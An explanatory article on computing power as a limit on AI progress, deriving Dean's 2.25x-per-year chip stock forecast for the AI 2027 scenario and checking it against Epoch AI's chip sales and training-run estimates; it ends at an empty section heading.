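# Computing power as the limit on AI progress: chip supply, algorithmic efficiency and AI scenarios

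## What compute is, how it is counted and what makes it a bottleneck

Compute is the processing work that AI systems use, or that the chips behind them could do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names it as one of three inputs that drive progress at the frontier of AI, along with better algorithms and data. More compute requires factories, memory chips, buildings and electricity, some of which have lead times of years, while copying an algorithm costs almost nothing once somebody has written the code. Anyone who forecasts fast AI progress has to estimate both how many chips the world can make and how much more those chips can do with better methods.

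People use "compute" to mean the chips, the number of calculations a chip can do per second, or the total number of calculations that went into one model. These can grow at quite different rates. An often quoted figure, 2.25x per year, is a forecast for growth in the world's stock of AI chips. It is easily mistaken for the growth of the compute used to train a model, which has been about twice as fast.

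### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, consists mostly of large tables of numbers, and running one mainly involves multiplying these tables together and adding up the results. Each entry in the result can be calculated independently, so thousands of small arithmetic units can work at the same time. The main families of AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all of them.

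Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until that output improves. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Most experiments come before the main training run, when researchers test ideas on a small scale to decide whether to include them. Inference is running the finished model, either to answer a customer's question or for another program. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need much more compute for inference than older models did.

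AI developers also use a large amount of compute for experiments and other development work, which the popular picture of training and inference leaves out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training runs of released models at about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the operations performed, because chips used for experiments sit idle more often, between runs or after a failed job. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference, according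 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

The smallest unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measure work done and FLOP per second measure speed, much as kilometres and kilometres per hour do. The H100, the Nvidia chip that was the workhorse of 2023 and 2024, reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (a million billion) on numbers of 16 bits. The size of a training run follows from a simple product:

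training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. Running 100,000 H100s for four months would yield about 10²⁷ FLOP at full speed and about 3.6 × 10²⁶ at 35% utilisation. Dean (2025) estimates in *Compute Forecast* that OpenAI did one run of about this size, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Data on closed models have been thin since early 2025, so there may well be larger runs.

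Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing power. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a common unit for comparing them. A Google TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, converts chips to H100e using their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Dean instead multiplies operations by the number of bits. The two methods usually give similar results, because a chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

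Both conventions use the speed on a chip's data sheet, which works fairly well for training. In inference, the arithmetic units are often idle while the chip waits for its memory, so a count in H100e can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6x in one year, compared with 2.6x for plain 8-bit compute.

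Companies and governments often state compute in gigawatts, the electric power that the chips or their data centres can draw. A current chip draws about a kilowatt at full load. The servers, network and cooling around it roughly double that, so it matters whether a figure refers to the chips alone or to the whole site.

Growth in compute looks slower when measured in gigawatts than in H100e, because newer chips do more work per watt, currently about 40% more each year. For example, a company might run 1,000 one-kilowatt chips, worth 1,000 H100e, and a year later add 2,000 chips that each draw the same power but do 40% more work. Its power would triple from 1 to 3 megawatts, while its compute would rise from 1,000 to 3,800 H100e. OpenAI's fleet drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet's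 compute roughly quadrupled each year over the same period, from 103,000 to 386,000 to 1.7 million H100e.

The unit affects comparisons between countries too. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 study of Europe's prospects in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% when measured in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt.

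### Stock, additions, share and training run

The compute stock is all the AI chips in existence at a given date. At the end of 2025 it was about 20 million H100e, counting every chip sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

Compute additions are the chips that the industry sells or installs in a given period. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. The stock can keep growing even if additions stay flat. If the industry kept shipping about 13 million H100e a year, the stock would grow by two-thirds in the first year and by 40% in the second, leaving aside chips that wear out.

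Each developer uses only part of the stock of chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.7 million H100e, between 10% and 15% of the chips in operation. A developer's compute can grow faster than the total stock only while its share rises, and that share has to stop rising somewhere short of 100%.

The size of the largest training run is measured in operations, not chips. It depends on how many of its chips a developer uses to train one model, and for how long. Training for six months instead of three on the same chips doubles the compute used. This is one reason training compute and chip sales can grow at such different rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports growth of 5x per year in the training compute of leading language models since 2020, and 2.5x per year in the chips sold each quarter since 2024.

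### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better methods get more out of the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency expresses how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance: after a 3x gain, a third of the compute suffices. Bengio and colleagues give the example of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and it still does better on a range of tests, among them a set of PhD-level science questions. To put hardware and methods on one scale, researchers multiply them:

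effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to a base year, when it equals 1. If training compute then grows 5x and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x, and a developer using the base-year methods would need 15 times the original number of operations to get the same model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write effective compute as A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. In their model, A rises through the use of experiment compute, E, which is not itself part of the product. A chip shortage would therefore both shrink training runs and slow the discovery of better methods.

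Before the present boom, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" already converted algorithmic progress into extra training compute, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The report used the compute it would take to train something like a human brain to estimate when AI would match people.

Effective compute is an accounting measure, though, and can't be observed directly. The formula assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in every run, large or small. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* questions this assumption, arguing that some methods save far more in large runs. If so, part of the apparent algorithmic progress is an effect of scale. Better training data also count as "algorithmic" gains under this definition, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance.

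### What it means for an input to bind

A binding constraint is the input that currently limits output. If each AI chip needs one processor and one block of memory, a plant with 100 processors and 60 blocks of memory can finish 60 chips. More processors would not raise output, but each extra block of memory would add one chip until output reaches 100. After that, processors become the binding constraint. In symbols, output = min(processors, memory).

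Chip production works similarly but needs more inputs, so it grows only as fast as the slowest of them allows. Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor, was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Writing in April 2025, Dean expected memory and advanced packaging (the joining of processor and memory on one base) to limit growth until the end of 2027, and the supply of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are printed, to limit it afterwards. Europe 2031 looks further ahead and predicts that the main constraint will be the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. These answers refer partly to different years, and when one constraint is relieved, another takes its place.

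Compute appears to limit the business of AI. The hourly rent of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get. It is harder to tell whether compute limits research, which also depends on people and ideas. In Dean's forecast, the leading company has AI systems that do research by late 2027. It could run many more of them, but it limits them to 6% of its compute because any more would only be waiting for chips to test their ideas on. Meanwhile, the share of compute used for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35%. Whether real laboratories would behave like this depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. The min formula is the extreme case because it allows no substitution at all.

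### AI scenarios and the figure of 2.25x

An AI scenario describes how AI could develop, with dates and numbers. Its assumptions about chips, money, algorithms and research have to fit into one sequence of events, so readers can check whether they are consistent. Some scenarios are sketches, such as the four for 2030 drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In these, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and shortages of hardware and energy are among the causes of the slowdown.

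*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is far more detailed, and people quote its compute figures more than any other scenario's. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of AI research until, at the end of 2027, they far surpass human researchers. Dean's *Compute Forecast* is the scenario's hardware supplement. Dean thinks the parts on chip production and distribution are largely independent of the story, while the parts on how the leading company uses its chips depend on it much more.

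The 2.25x comes from the part on production, where Dean adds up what the supply chain can deliver. It describes the compute stock. Even within *AI 2027* the training runs grow about twice as fast:

| Quantity in Dean's forecast | 2025 | 2027 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stock | 10 million H100e (March) | 100 million H100e (December) | 2.25x |
| Compute additions | 11 million H100e | 60 million H100e | about 2.3x |
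| Compute of the leading company | about 0.5 million H100e (March) | 15–20 million H100e (December) | 3.4x |
| Largest training run | 10²⁷ FLOP (ends in May) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (ends in March) | about 5x |

Dean states the rates for the stock and for the leading company; the other two follow from the figures beside them. The company in the story gets a rising share of a growing stock and also trains for longer. Confusing the first row with the last leads to a large error, because over three years, growth of 2.25x per year multiplies a quantity by 11, while 5x per year multiplies it by 125.

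## How the estimate of 2.25x growth per year was built

The figure of 2.25x is the product of two growth rates. Dean, who forecasts chip production and use at the AI Futures Project, estimates that each square millimetre of new AI chip does about 1.35x as much computation as a year earlier. Factories meanwhile turn out about 1.65x as much chip area each year:

1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23

The small gap to 2.25 probably comes from rounding. Dean gets the production rate by dividing 2 by 1.2, which is closer to 1.67, and 1.35 × 1.67 is about 2.25.

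The forecast covers only what Dean calls AI-relevant compute, roughly the computing power of chips at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. That threshold lies just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021, and excludes the ordinary processors that run most servers.

### Chip efficiency: 1.35x per year

Dean defines efficiency as a chip's peak processing speed divided by its area. The 1.35x figure extrapolates a historical trend from Epoch AI, probably its finding that the 16-bit performance of AI hardware has risen 36% per year, doubling every 2.3 years. However, that trend is in performance per chip rather than per unit of area. If chips also grew larger, some of the 36% came from the extra area, which Dean counts separately under production.

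Dean's comparison with Nvidia's product plans avoids this problem. The B200, successor to the H100, does 2.5 times as many operations per second, and Dean expected the Rubin R200, the standard chip of 2027, to do 6 times as many as the H100. But the R200 would have about 2.4 times the H100's area, so performance per unit of area would grow by 6 / 2.4 = 2.5x in three years, or 1.36x per year.

Rubin's specifications were partly rumour at the time. Dean estimated the gain from the B200 to the R200 by multiplying 1.2x for a larger chip, 1.7x for a finer manufacturing process and 1.1x for other improvements. The result is 2.24x, a little below the forecast's 2.4x, though using the lower number would only cut the yearly gain to 1.33x. Dean, commenting online as romeo, later noted that a reader had reached about the same gain per unit of area by a different method.

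Dean also treats Nvidia's leading chips as representative of the average chip, reasoning that they make up most of the market and that rivals such as Google's TPUs depend on the same advances at TSMC.

For 2027, Dean raises the average new chip's efficiency from the trend value of 2.2 times the H100's to 2.4 times, because in the *AI 2027* scenario AI systems help to design specialised inference chips that year. This adjustment is the only part of the production model that depends on the scenario's story, and it accounts for about 5 million of the 60 million H100e produced in 2027.

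### Chip production: 1.65x per year

Dean ruled out wafers as a limit on chip production until 2027. Dean estimated that in 2023 TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers on its N5 and N3 production lines, which make the processors for leading AI chips. Each wafer yields about 28 working chips the size of an H100, so the lines could have made 70 million of them. AI chips used about 3% of that capacity, enough for about 2 million. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, Dean thought it would need no more than about 40% of the 2023 capacity by 2027, and new lines add around 15% to capacity each year.

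Packaging had no such slack, since AI chips already took up most of TSMC's packaging capacity. According to Dean, packaging and memory production lines both grew about 2.5x between 2023 and 2024, but the companies were planning for slower growth after that. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reported that TSMC planned to expand CoWoS, its main form of advanced packaging, by over 60% per year. Fortune (2024) reported that SK Hynix, the Korean firm that makes about 60% of high-bandwidth memory, expected demand for AI memory to grow about 60% per year.

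Dean adjusted these plans twice. The first adjustment raised the growth of both packaging and memory capacity from 1.6x to 2x per year. Dean reasoned that the companies had just grown much faster than that and would probably beat their own guidance. Some evidence supported this for packaging. TSMC said in October 2024 that it would double its CoWoS packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025, according to TechSpot.

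Dean then divided by 1.2, because newer products are harder to make. Memory makers were moving from stacks of 8 layers to 12 and then 16, and packaging companies were moving towards stacking chips. These changes force manufacturers to convert production lines and, at first, discard more faulty parts. A company that doubled its capacity would therefore ship only 1.67x as much.

The two adjustments nearly cancel. Companies announced growth of 1.6x, which Dean raised to 2x and then lowered to 1.65x. Someone who rejects both adjustments gets almost the same forecast, but accepting only one changes it a lot.

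TSMC's guidance also changed over time. TrendForce's *TSMC Plans Rapid CoWoS Expansion Through 2026 in Response to Client Demand* (2024) quotes a TSMC vice president who expected CoWoS capacity to grow over 50% per year from 2022 to 2026. In April 2025, the month the forecast came out, SK Hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory to grow about 50% per year until 2028, according to Asia Business Daily's *HBM Demand to Grow at an Average Annual Rate of 50%*. SK Hynix's figure describes demand, which may differ from what its factories can supply.

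### From yearly production to 100 million H100e

Multiplying efficiency by chip area gives the compute added each year, and the additions build up into the stock:

| Dean's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the average new chip (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
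| Compute additions (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Compute stock at year's end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are also estimates, because chip makers don't publish their output in H100e. For 2024, Dean started with a report implying that Nvidia had shipped about 3 million H100e, then added about 2 million for Google, Amazon, AMD and others. Spending was split similarly, with Nvidia's chip revenue making up about $100 billion of the roughly $180 billion that the industry spent on AI chips. The stock in 2027 is slightly below the sum of all additions because Dean assumes that a chip lasts about four years.

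1.35 × 1.65 gives the growth rate of additions, while the headline figure is the growth rate of the stock. If additions grow at a steady rate for several years, the stock ends up growing at the same rate because most of it is recent. In the table, the stock grows 2.1x in 2025, 2.2x in 2026 and 2.5x in 2027.

The start and end points give a further check. The stock rises from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, which is two and three-quarter years:

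(100 ÷ 10)^(1/2.75) = 2.31

Dean loosely calls this period three years, and a tenfold rise over three full years would be 2.15x per year. Starting from 8.5 million at the end of 2024 gives 2.27x. The headline figure of 2.25x is a fair summary of all three estimates.

Dean expected the growth of chip production to fall from 1.65x to around 1.25x per year after 2027, once wafers became the limit. The forecast includes no calculation for the 1.25x figure. By its own figures, 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027 would fill only about a fifth of the N5 and N3 lines if those kept growing by 15% a year, which suggests that wafers would become the limit later. But makers of phones and computers also need these lines, and Dean expected Rubin to use only N3, so less capacity is available for AI chips than the combined total implies.

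A slowdown in production would also take time to slow the stock's growth. If production grew 1.25x and efficiency 1.35x in 2028, the industry would add about 100 million H100e that year and the stock would still double. Europe 2031, which builds on Dean's model, also gives a figure of 1.25x, but for growth in the world's total AI compute by 2031. That is a much sharper slowdown than 1.25x growth in chip production.

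### From 2.25x to 3.4x for the leading company

Dean makes separate estimates for the owners and users of AI chips because the companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Microsoft, for example, rents many of its chips to OpenAI.

The 2025 estimate for owners starts from their spending plans. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending, and Dean assumed that 70% would go to AI servers. At $23,000 per H100e, this $56 billion would buy about 2.4 million H100e.

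Dean estimated OpenAI's chip use from its costs. In the comments, romeo divides about $6 billion of yearly compute spending by a rental price of $2.50 per H100 per hour, which gives an average of 274,000 H100s in use throughout the year. The published forecast has a slightly lower average of 250,000 for 2024, with the number in use rising to 460,000 by December, about 5% of the world's stock.

Dean expected the leading company's share to reach 15–20% by the end of 2027. The illustration uses OpenAI as the leader, and Microsoft expands quickly to serve it. OpenAI also spends about $90 billion on its own chips, enough for 6% of the world's compute. Smaller users lose share, with the rest of the United States falling from 23% of use to 11%. Most of these 2027 shares are Dean's guesses about which companies will have the revenue and backers to keep buying, rather than results of a calculation.

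Dean puts the growth of the company's share at about 1.5x per year, which gives the growth of its compute:

2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4

This fits the end points reasonably well. Growing from 460,000 H100e in December 2024 to between 15 and 20 million three years later requires an increase of 3.2x to 3.5x per year. Dean also describes the increase as 40x between March 2025 and December 2027, but that would require 3.8x per year. At 3.4x, the company would reach only about 15 million H100e, the bottom of the range.

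A company with 20% of the world's compute would have all of it in four years if its share kept growing 1.5x per year.

### The predicted training runs

To get from chips to training runs, Dean multiplies the world's stock by the company's share and by the fraction of its compute that it spends on training:

| Model in the scenario | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Fraction used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
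|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 10²⁸ more |

The last column can be checked using romeo's rule of thumb that one H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 10²¹ FLOP per month. For Agent-2, 14% of 38 million H100e is 5.3 million, and 36% of that is 1.9 million. Over twelve months these chips would perform 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to the forecast's 2 × 10²⁸. That is about 1,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. The same calculation gives about 5 × 10²⁷ for Agent-1, against 4 × 10²⁷ in the forecast.

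The match is worse for Agent-0, whose 240,000 H100e would perform almost 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in eight months, nearly twice the stated figure. Lower utilisation could explain part of the difference, as Dean uses values between 20% and 40% in different parts of the forecast. The difference affects the growth rate of the largest training run, which is measured from Agent-0. The stated figures give a rate of about 5x per year, while the recalculated ones give slightly under 4x.

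The scenario has no large new training run from scratch after March 2027. The company makes Agent-3 and Agent-4 by further training the large model from 2026, and the fraction of compute spent on training falls by almost half as the company gives more of its chips to automated research. So the largest single run stops growing in the forecast while the stock of chips is growing fastest.

By early 2026, the AI Futures Project judged compute growth to be mostly on pace with its AI 2027 scenario, except possibly for the largest training run (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

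### How far the result depends on judgement

Dean uses the label "uncertain but informed" for the sections on production, on distribution, on running AI researchers, and on training runs, costs and power. Dean labels only the section on how the leading company divides up its compute "exploratory", and calls it a best guess, not an informed forecast. But the training-run forecast uses that section's fractions of 40%, 36%, 24% and 20%, so the predicted 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is less certain than its label suggests.

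In the production model, the past trend in chip performance and the estimates of earlier shipments are based on data, though it is sometimes thin. The 1.6x figure came from the companies. The increase to 2x and the 1.2x penalty are Dean's judgement, and Dean applies the same two numbers to packaging and memory, although these are different industries with different technical problems.

A simple recalculation shows how much each input matters. It starts from Dean's figures for 2024, a stock of 8.5 million H100e and production of 5 million, and assumes that production grows at a constant rate for three years and no chips wear out. For the efficiency trend, it uses the range from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, in which performance doubles every 2.1 to 2.6 years, or grows by a factor of 1.31 to 1.39 per year.

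| Assumption | Growth of additions per year | Stock at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's inputs (capacity 2x, penalty 1.2x, efficiency 1.35x) | 2.25x | 102 million H100e |
| Efficiency grows 1.31x | 2.18x | 95 million |
| Efficiency grows 1.39x | 2.32x | 109 million |
| Penalty of 1.3x | 2.08x | 85 million |
| Penalty of 1.1x | 2.45x | 125 million |
| No penalty | 2.7x | 157 million |
| Capacity grows 1.6x, no penalty | 2.16x | 93 million |
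| Capacity grows 1.6x, penalty of 1.2x | 1.8x | 63 million |

The estimate depends heavily on the manufacturing penalty, for which Dean gives no measurement, and very little on the efficiency trend within its measured range. If new packaging and memory had caused no trouble, the projected stock would be more than 150 million H100e. If the companies had only kept to their plans and had also run into the difficulties Dean foresaw, it would be little more than 60 million. The lower figure assumes that the companies' plans did not already account for these difficulties, which seems unlikely for SK Hynix, whose figure described demand, but possible for TSMC, whose figure described capacity.

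Doubling capacity for three years in a row was also a bold assumption. In *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, Nenni posted estimates on an industry forum that put TSMC's packaging capacity at around 37,500 wafers per month in 2024, 70,000 in 2025 and 100,000 in 2026, taking the middle of each range. Capacity would therefore grow 1.9x in 2025 but only 1.4x in 2026. The estimates are informal, but they suggest that Dean's 2x fit 2025 better than 2026.

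The calculation does not include demand. Dean assumes that buyers will pay for everything the supply chain delivers, which means about $1 trillion of spending on AI data centres in 2027, up from $270 billion in 2024.

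## What has been measured since, and why training compute grows faster than chip supply

Dean's forecast for chips has mostly held up. Dean predicted a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the industry had sold about 20 million by then. Training compute has grown about twice as fast as chip sales. It can outgrow the chip supply only while developers keep training for longer, taking a larger share of the world's chips or putting more of their own chips into one run, and all three have limits.

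### How chip sales become H100-equivalents

Most makers don't say how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI has to work it out from other figures. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe a different method for each company. For Nvidia and AMD, they split the revenue from AI chips between models and divide each part by an estimated price. AMD, for example, said that its MI300 chips brought in over $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024. At around $12,500 each, that makes 80,000 chips. The MI300X does 1.32 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so:

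$1 billion ÷ $12,500 × 1.32 ≈ 106,000 H100e

Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so You and colleagues start from Broadcom's revenue and estimate the price of a TPU from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, they count about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses that serve the developer Anthropic, and take these to be roughly half of the total. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000.

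In most of the resulting 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower, according to Epoch AI. Its estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, partly because Nvidia has disclosed some shipment totals, and least reliable for Amazon. Since Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, the total is more reliable than the figures for some of the smaller makers. The database omits minor chip makers, which makes the total too low, and does not subtract chips that have worn out, which makes it too high. Both errors are probably small because most of the stock is new.

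### From 6x to 2.5x

Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown by an average of about 3.3x per year since 2022, though growth slowed a lot over that period. Quarterly sales in its database rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the same quarter of 2023, almost six times as much. Nvidia's H100 and its close relative the H200 account for nearly nine-tenths of the increase. ChatGPT had just created a rush for chips, and Nvidia had a much faster chip to sell.

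Since 2024 additions have grown about 2.5x per year. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds that they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, which is more than the database shows for all makers in 2023.

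The measured growth rate depends heavily on the period chosen. An earlier Epoch AI series, which covered only Nvidia's chips but went back to 2019, showed the stock growing 2.3x per year. That is close to Dean's forecast of 2.25x, but Dean was forecasting the years after 2024, while the Epoch figure averages the boom with several slower years before it.

### Scoring the forecast for 2025

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimates |
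|---|---|---|
| Compute additions in 2024 | 5 million H100e | about 5 million |
| Compute stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | about 7 million |
| Compute additions in 2025 | 11 million H100e | about 13 million |
| Compute stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million sold, 12–16 million operating |
| Compute of the leading company in late 2025 | about 1.6 million H100e | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
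| Largest training run finished by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or less, among known runs |
| Largest training run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, among known runs |

The fairest comparison for the 18 million is with the 20 million H100e sold, because Dean did not allow for the time it takes to install new chips. The 2 million difference is well within the uncertainty of the sales data.

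The lower figures are the better guide to how much compute was actually running, and by those figures the forecast was 2 to 6 million too high. Nobody knows the typical delay very well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 servers waited months in early 2025 because the racks overheated.

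The forecast was also accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. Dean started from too large a stock and expected it to grow 2.1x in 2025, when it about tripled. The gap in the starting stock goes back to the end of 2023, for which Dean estimated a stock of 4 million H100e, while the sales in Epoch AI's database up to then total 1.6 million. Part of this gap exists because the database has no figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei before 2024.

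### Why the stock's growth drifts towards 2.5x

A stock that tripled in 2025 won't keep tripling if additions grow only 2.5x per year. Suppose last year's additions make up a fraction *a* of the stock, and additions grow by a factor *g*. Then, leaving aside chips that wear out:

growth of the stock = 1 + *a* × *g*

At the end of 2025, *a* was 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65. If *g* is 2.5, the stock grows 1 + 0.65 × 2.5 = 2.63x in the following year. That year's additions are a slightly smaller fraction of the stock, so the stock grows more slowly the year after. Annual growth settles at 2.5x as *a* falls to 0.6, because 1 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.5.

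| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Stock at year's end (million H100e) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (estimate) | 13 | 20 | about 3x |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.63x |
| 2027 | 81 | 134 | 2.55x |
| 2028 | 203 | 337 | 2.52x |

Epoch AI puts the growth of 8-bit compute over the past year at 2.6x, which fits this path. If that rate continued, the stock at the end of 2027 would be about 134 million H100e, a third more than Dean's 100 million. The stock would still reach 98 million if additions only doubled each year, to 26 million and then 52 million. The table is only an extrapolation, though, and 81 million H100e is a lot for factories to produce in one year.

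### What is known about the largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates how many operations were used to train individual models and fits a trend to those that were among the five largest when released. It finds that training compute has grown 5x per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, for a total increase of about 10,000x.

These estimates depend partly on information from developers, who now disclose less. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it also had to identify candidates by their test results, selecting those that scored at least as well as GPT-4 and a few other models of that size. This works less well each year, because better methods let developers reach the same score with less compute. The 5x rate describes the years before 2025 much better than the period since early 2025, for which there is so little data on closed models.

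The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used half the compute that Dean predicted for the run ending in May 2025 and an eighth of the compute predicted for the run ending in February 2026. If training compute grew 5x per year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Nobody has disclosed a run of that size. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had gone substantially beyond GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but stressed that it was extremely uncertain.

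Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and that it strengthened doubts inside AI companies about ever larger training runs. A chip shortage is a less convincing explanation for why they held back. OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.39 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025, which averages about 0.9 million if it grew at a steady percentage rate. By the rule of thumb that one H100 performs 10²¹ FLOP per month, that fleet could do about 10²⁸ FLOP in the year.

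How much of this compute went into final training runs is uncertain. Dean assumed 40%. Research and development took half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If final runs still used only a tenth of that half, as Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, they would total 5% of 10²⁸ FLOP, or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which happens to equal the estimate for Grok 4. This calculation is crude, and the share may well have changed, but it shows how a forecast can be right about chips and still overestimate the compute used in final training runs by a factor of eight.

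It also leaves plenty of room for large runs that nobody has announced. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. By the same rule of thumb, it could repeat Grok 4's training in ten days.

### How training can outgrow the supply of chips

The size of a developer's largest run is proportional to the product of four quantities, so their growth rates multiply:

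compute stock × developer's share × fraction used for the run × length of the run

Only the stock of chips can keep growing for many years, because a share or fraction cannot exceed 100% and lengthening a training run eventually does more harm than good.

OpenAI's compute grew about 4x per year in 2024 and 2025, partly because the total stock of chips grew and partly because its share of that stock rose. Frontier training runs have also lengthened by about 1.4x per year. Even if the fraction of OpenAI's compute used for one run stayed the same, these two factors would increase the compute per run by 4 × 1.4 = 5.6x per year, more than enough to match the 5x trend.

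The fraction must also have risen over a longer period. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x per year between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips in each machine and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x per year. For company-owned machines, overall speed grew 2.7x per year. Multiplying by 1.4 for longer training runs gives 3.8x, still short of 5x. Developers probably made up the difference by using more of each machine, or several machines at once, and by getting more work out of each chip. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, a scientific research machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, so training runs started well below the capacity of the leading machine. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and may omit some of the most important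 machines.

Single sites have grown faster in the last two years. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x per year. Larger sites make it easier to use many chips in one training run, because chips that are close together can exchange data quickly. This pace may not last. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, but the record would need to reach about 6 million by then to keep doubling every seven months. If growth does slow, a developer could still spread a run over several sites.

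Using a larger fraction of compute for the final training run can give a large one-time boost. If a company that used 5% of its compute for final runs moved to a single run with 40%, that run would be eight times as large. If training compute grows 5x per year, this equals about 16 months of growth.

### Why runs will probably stop getting longer

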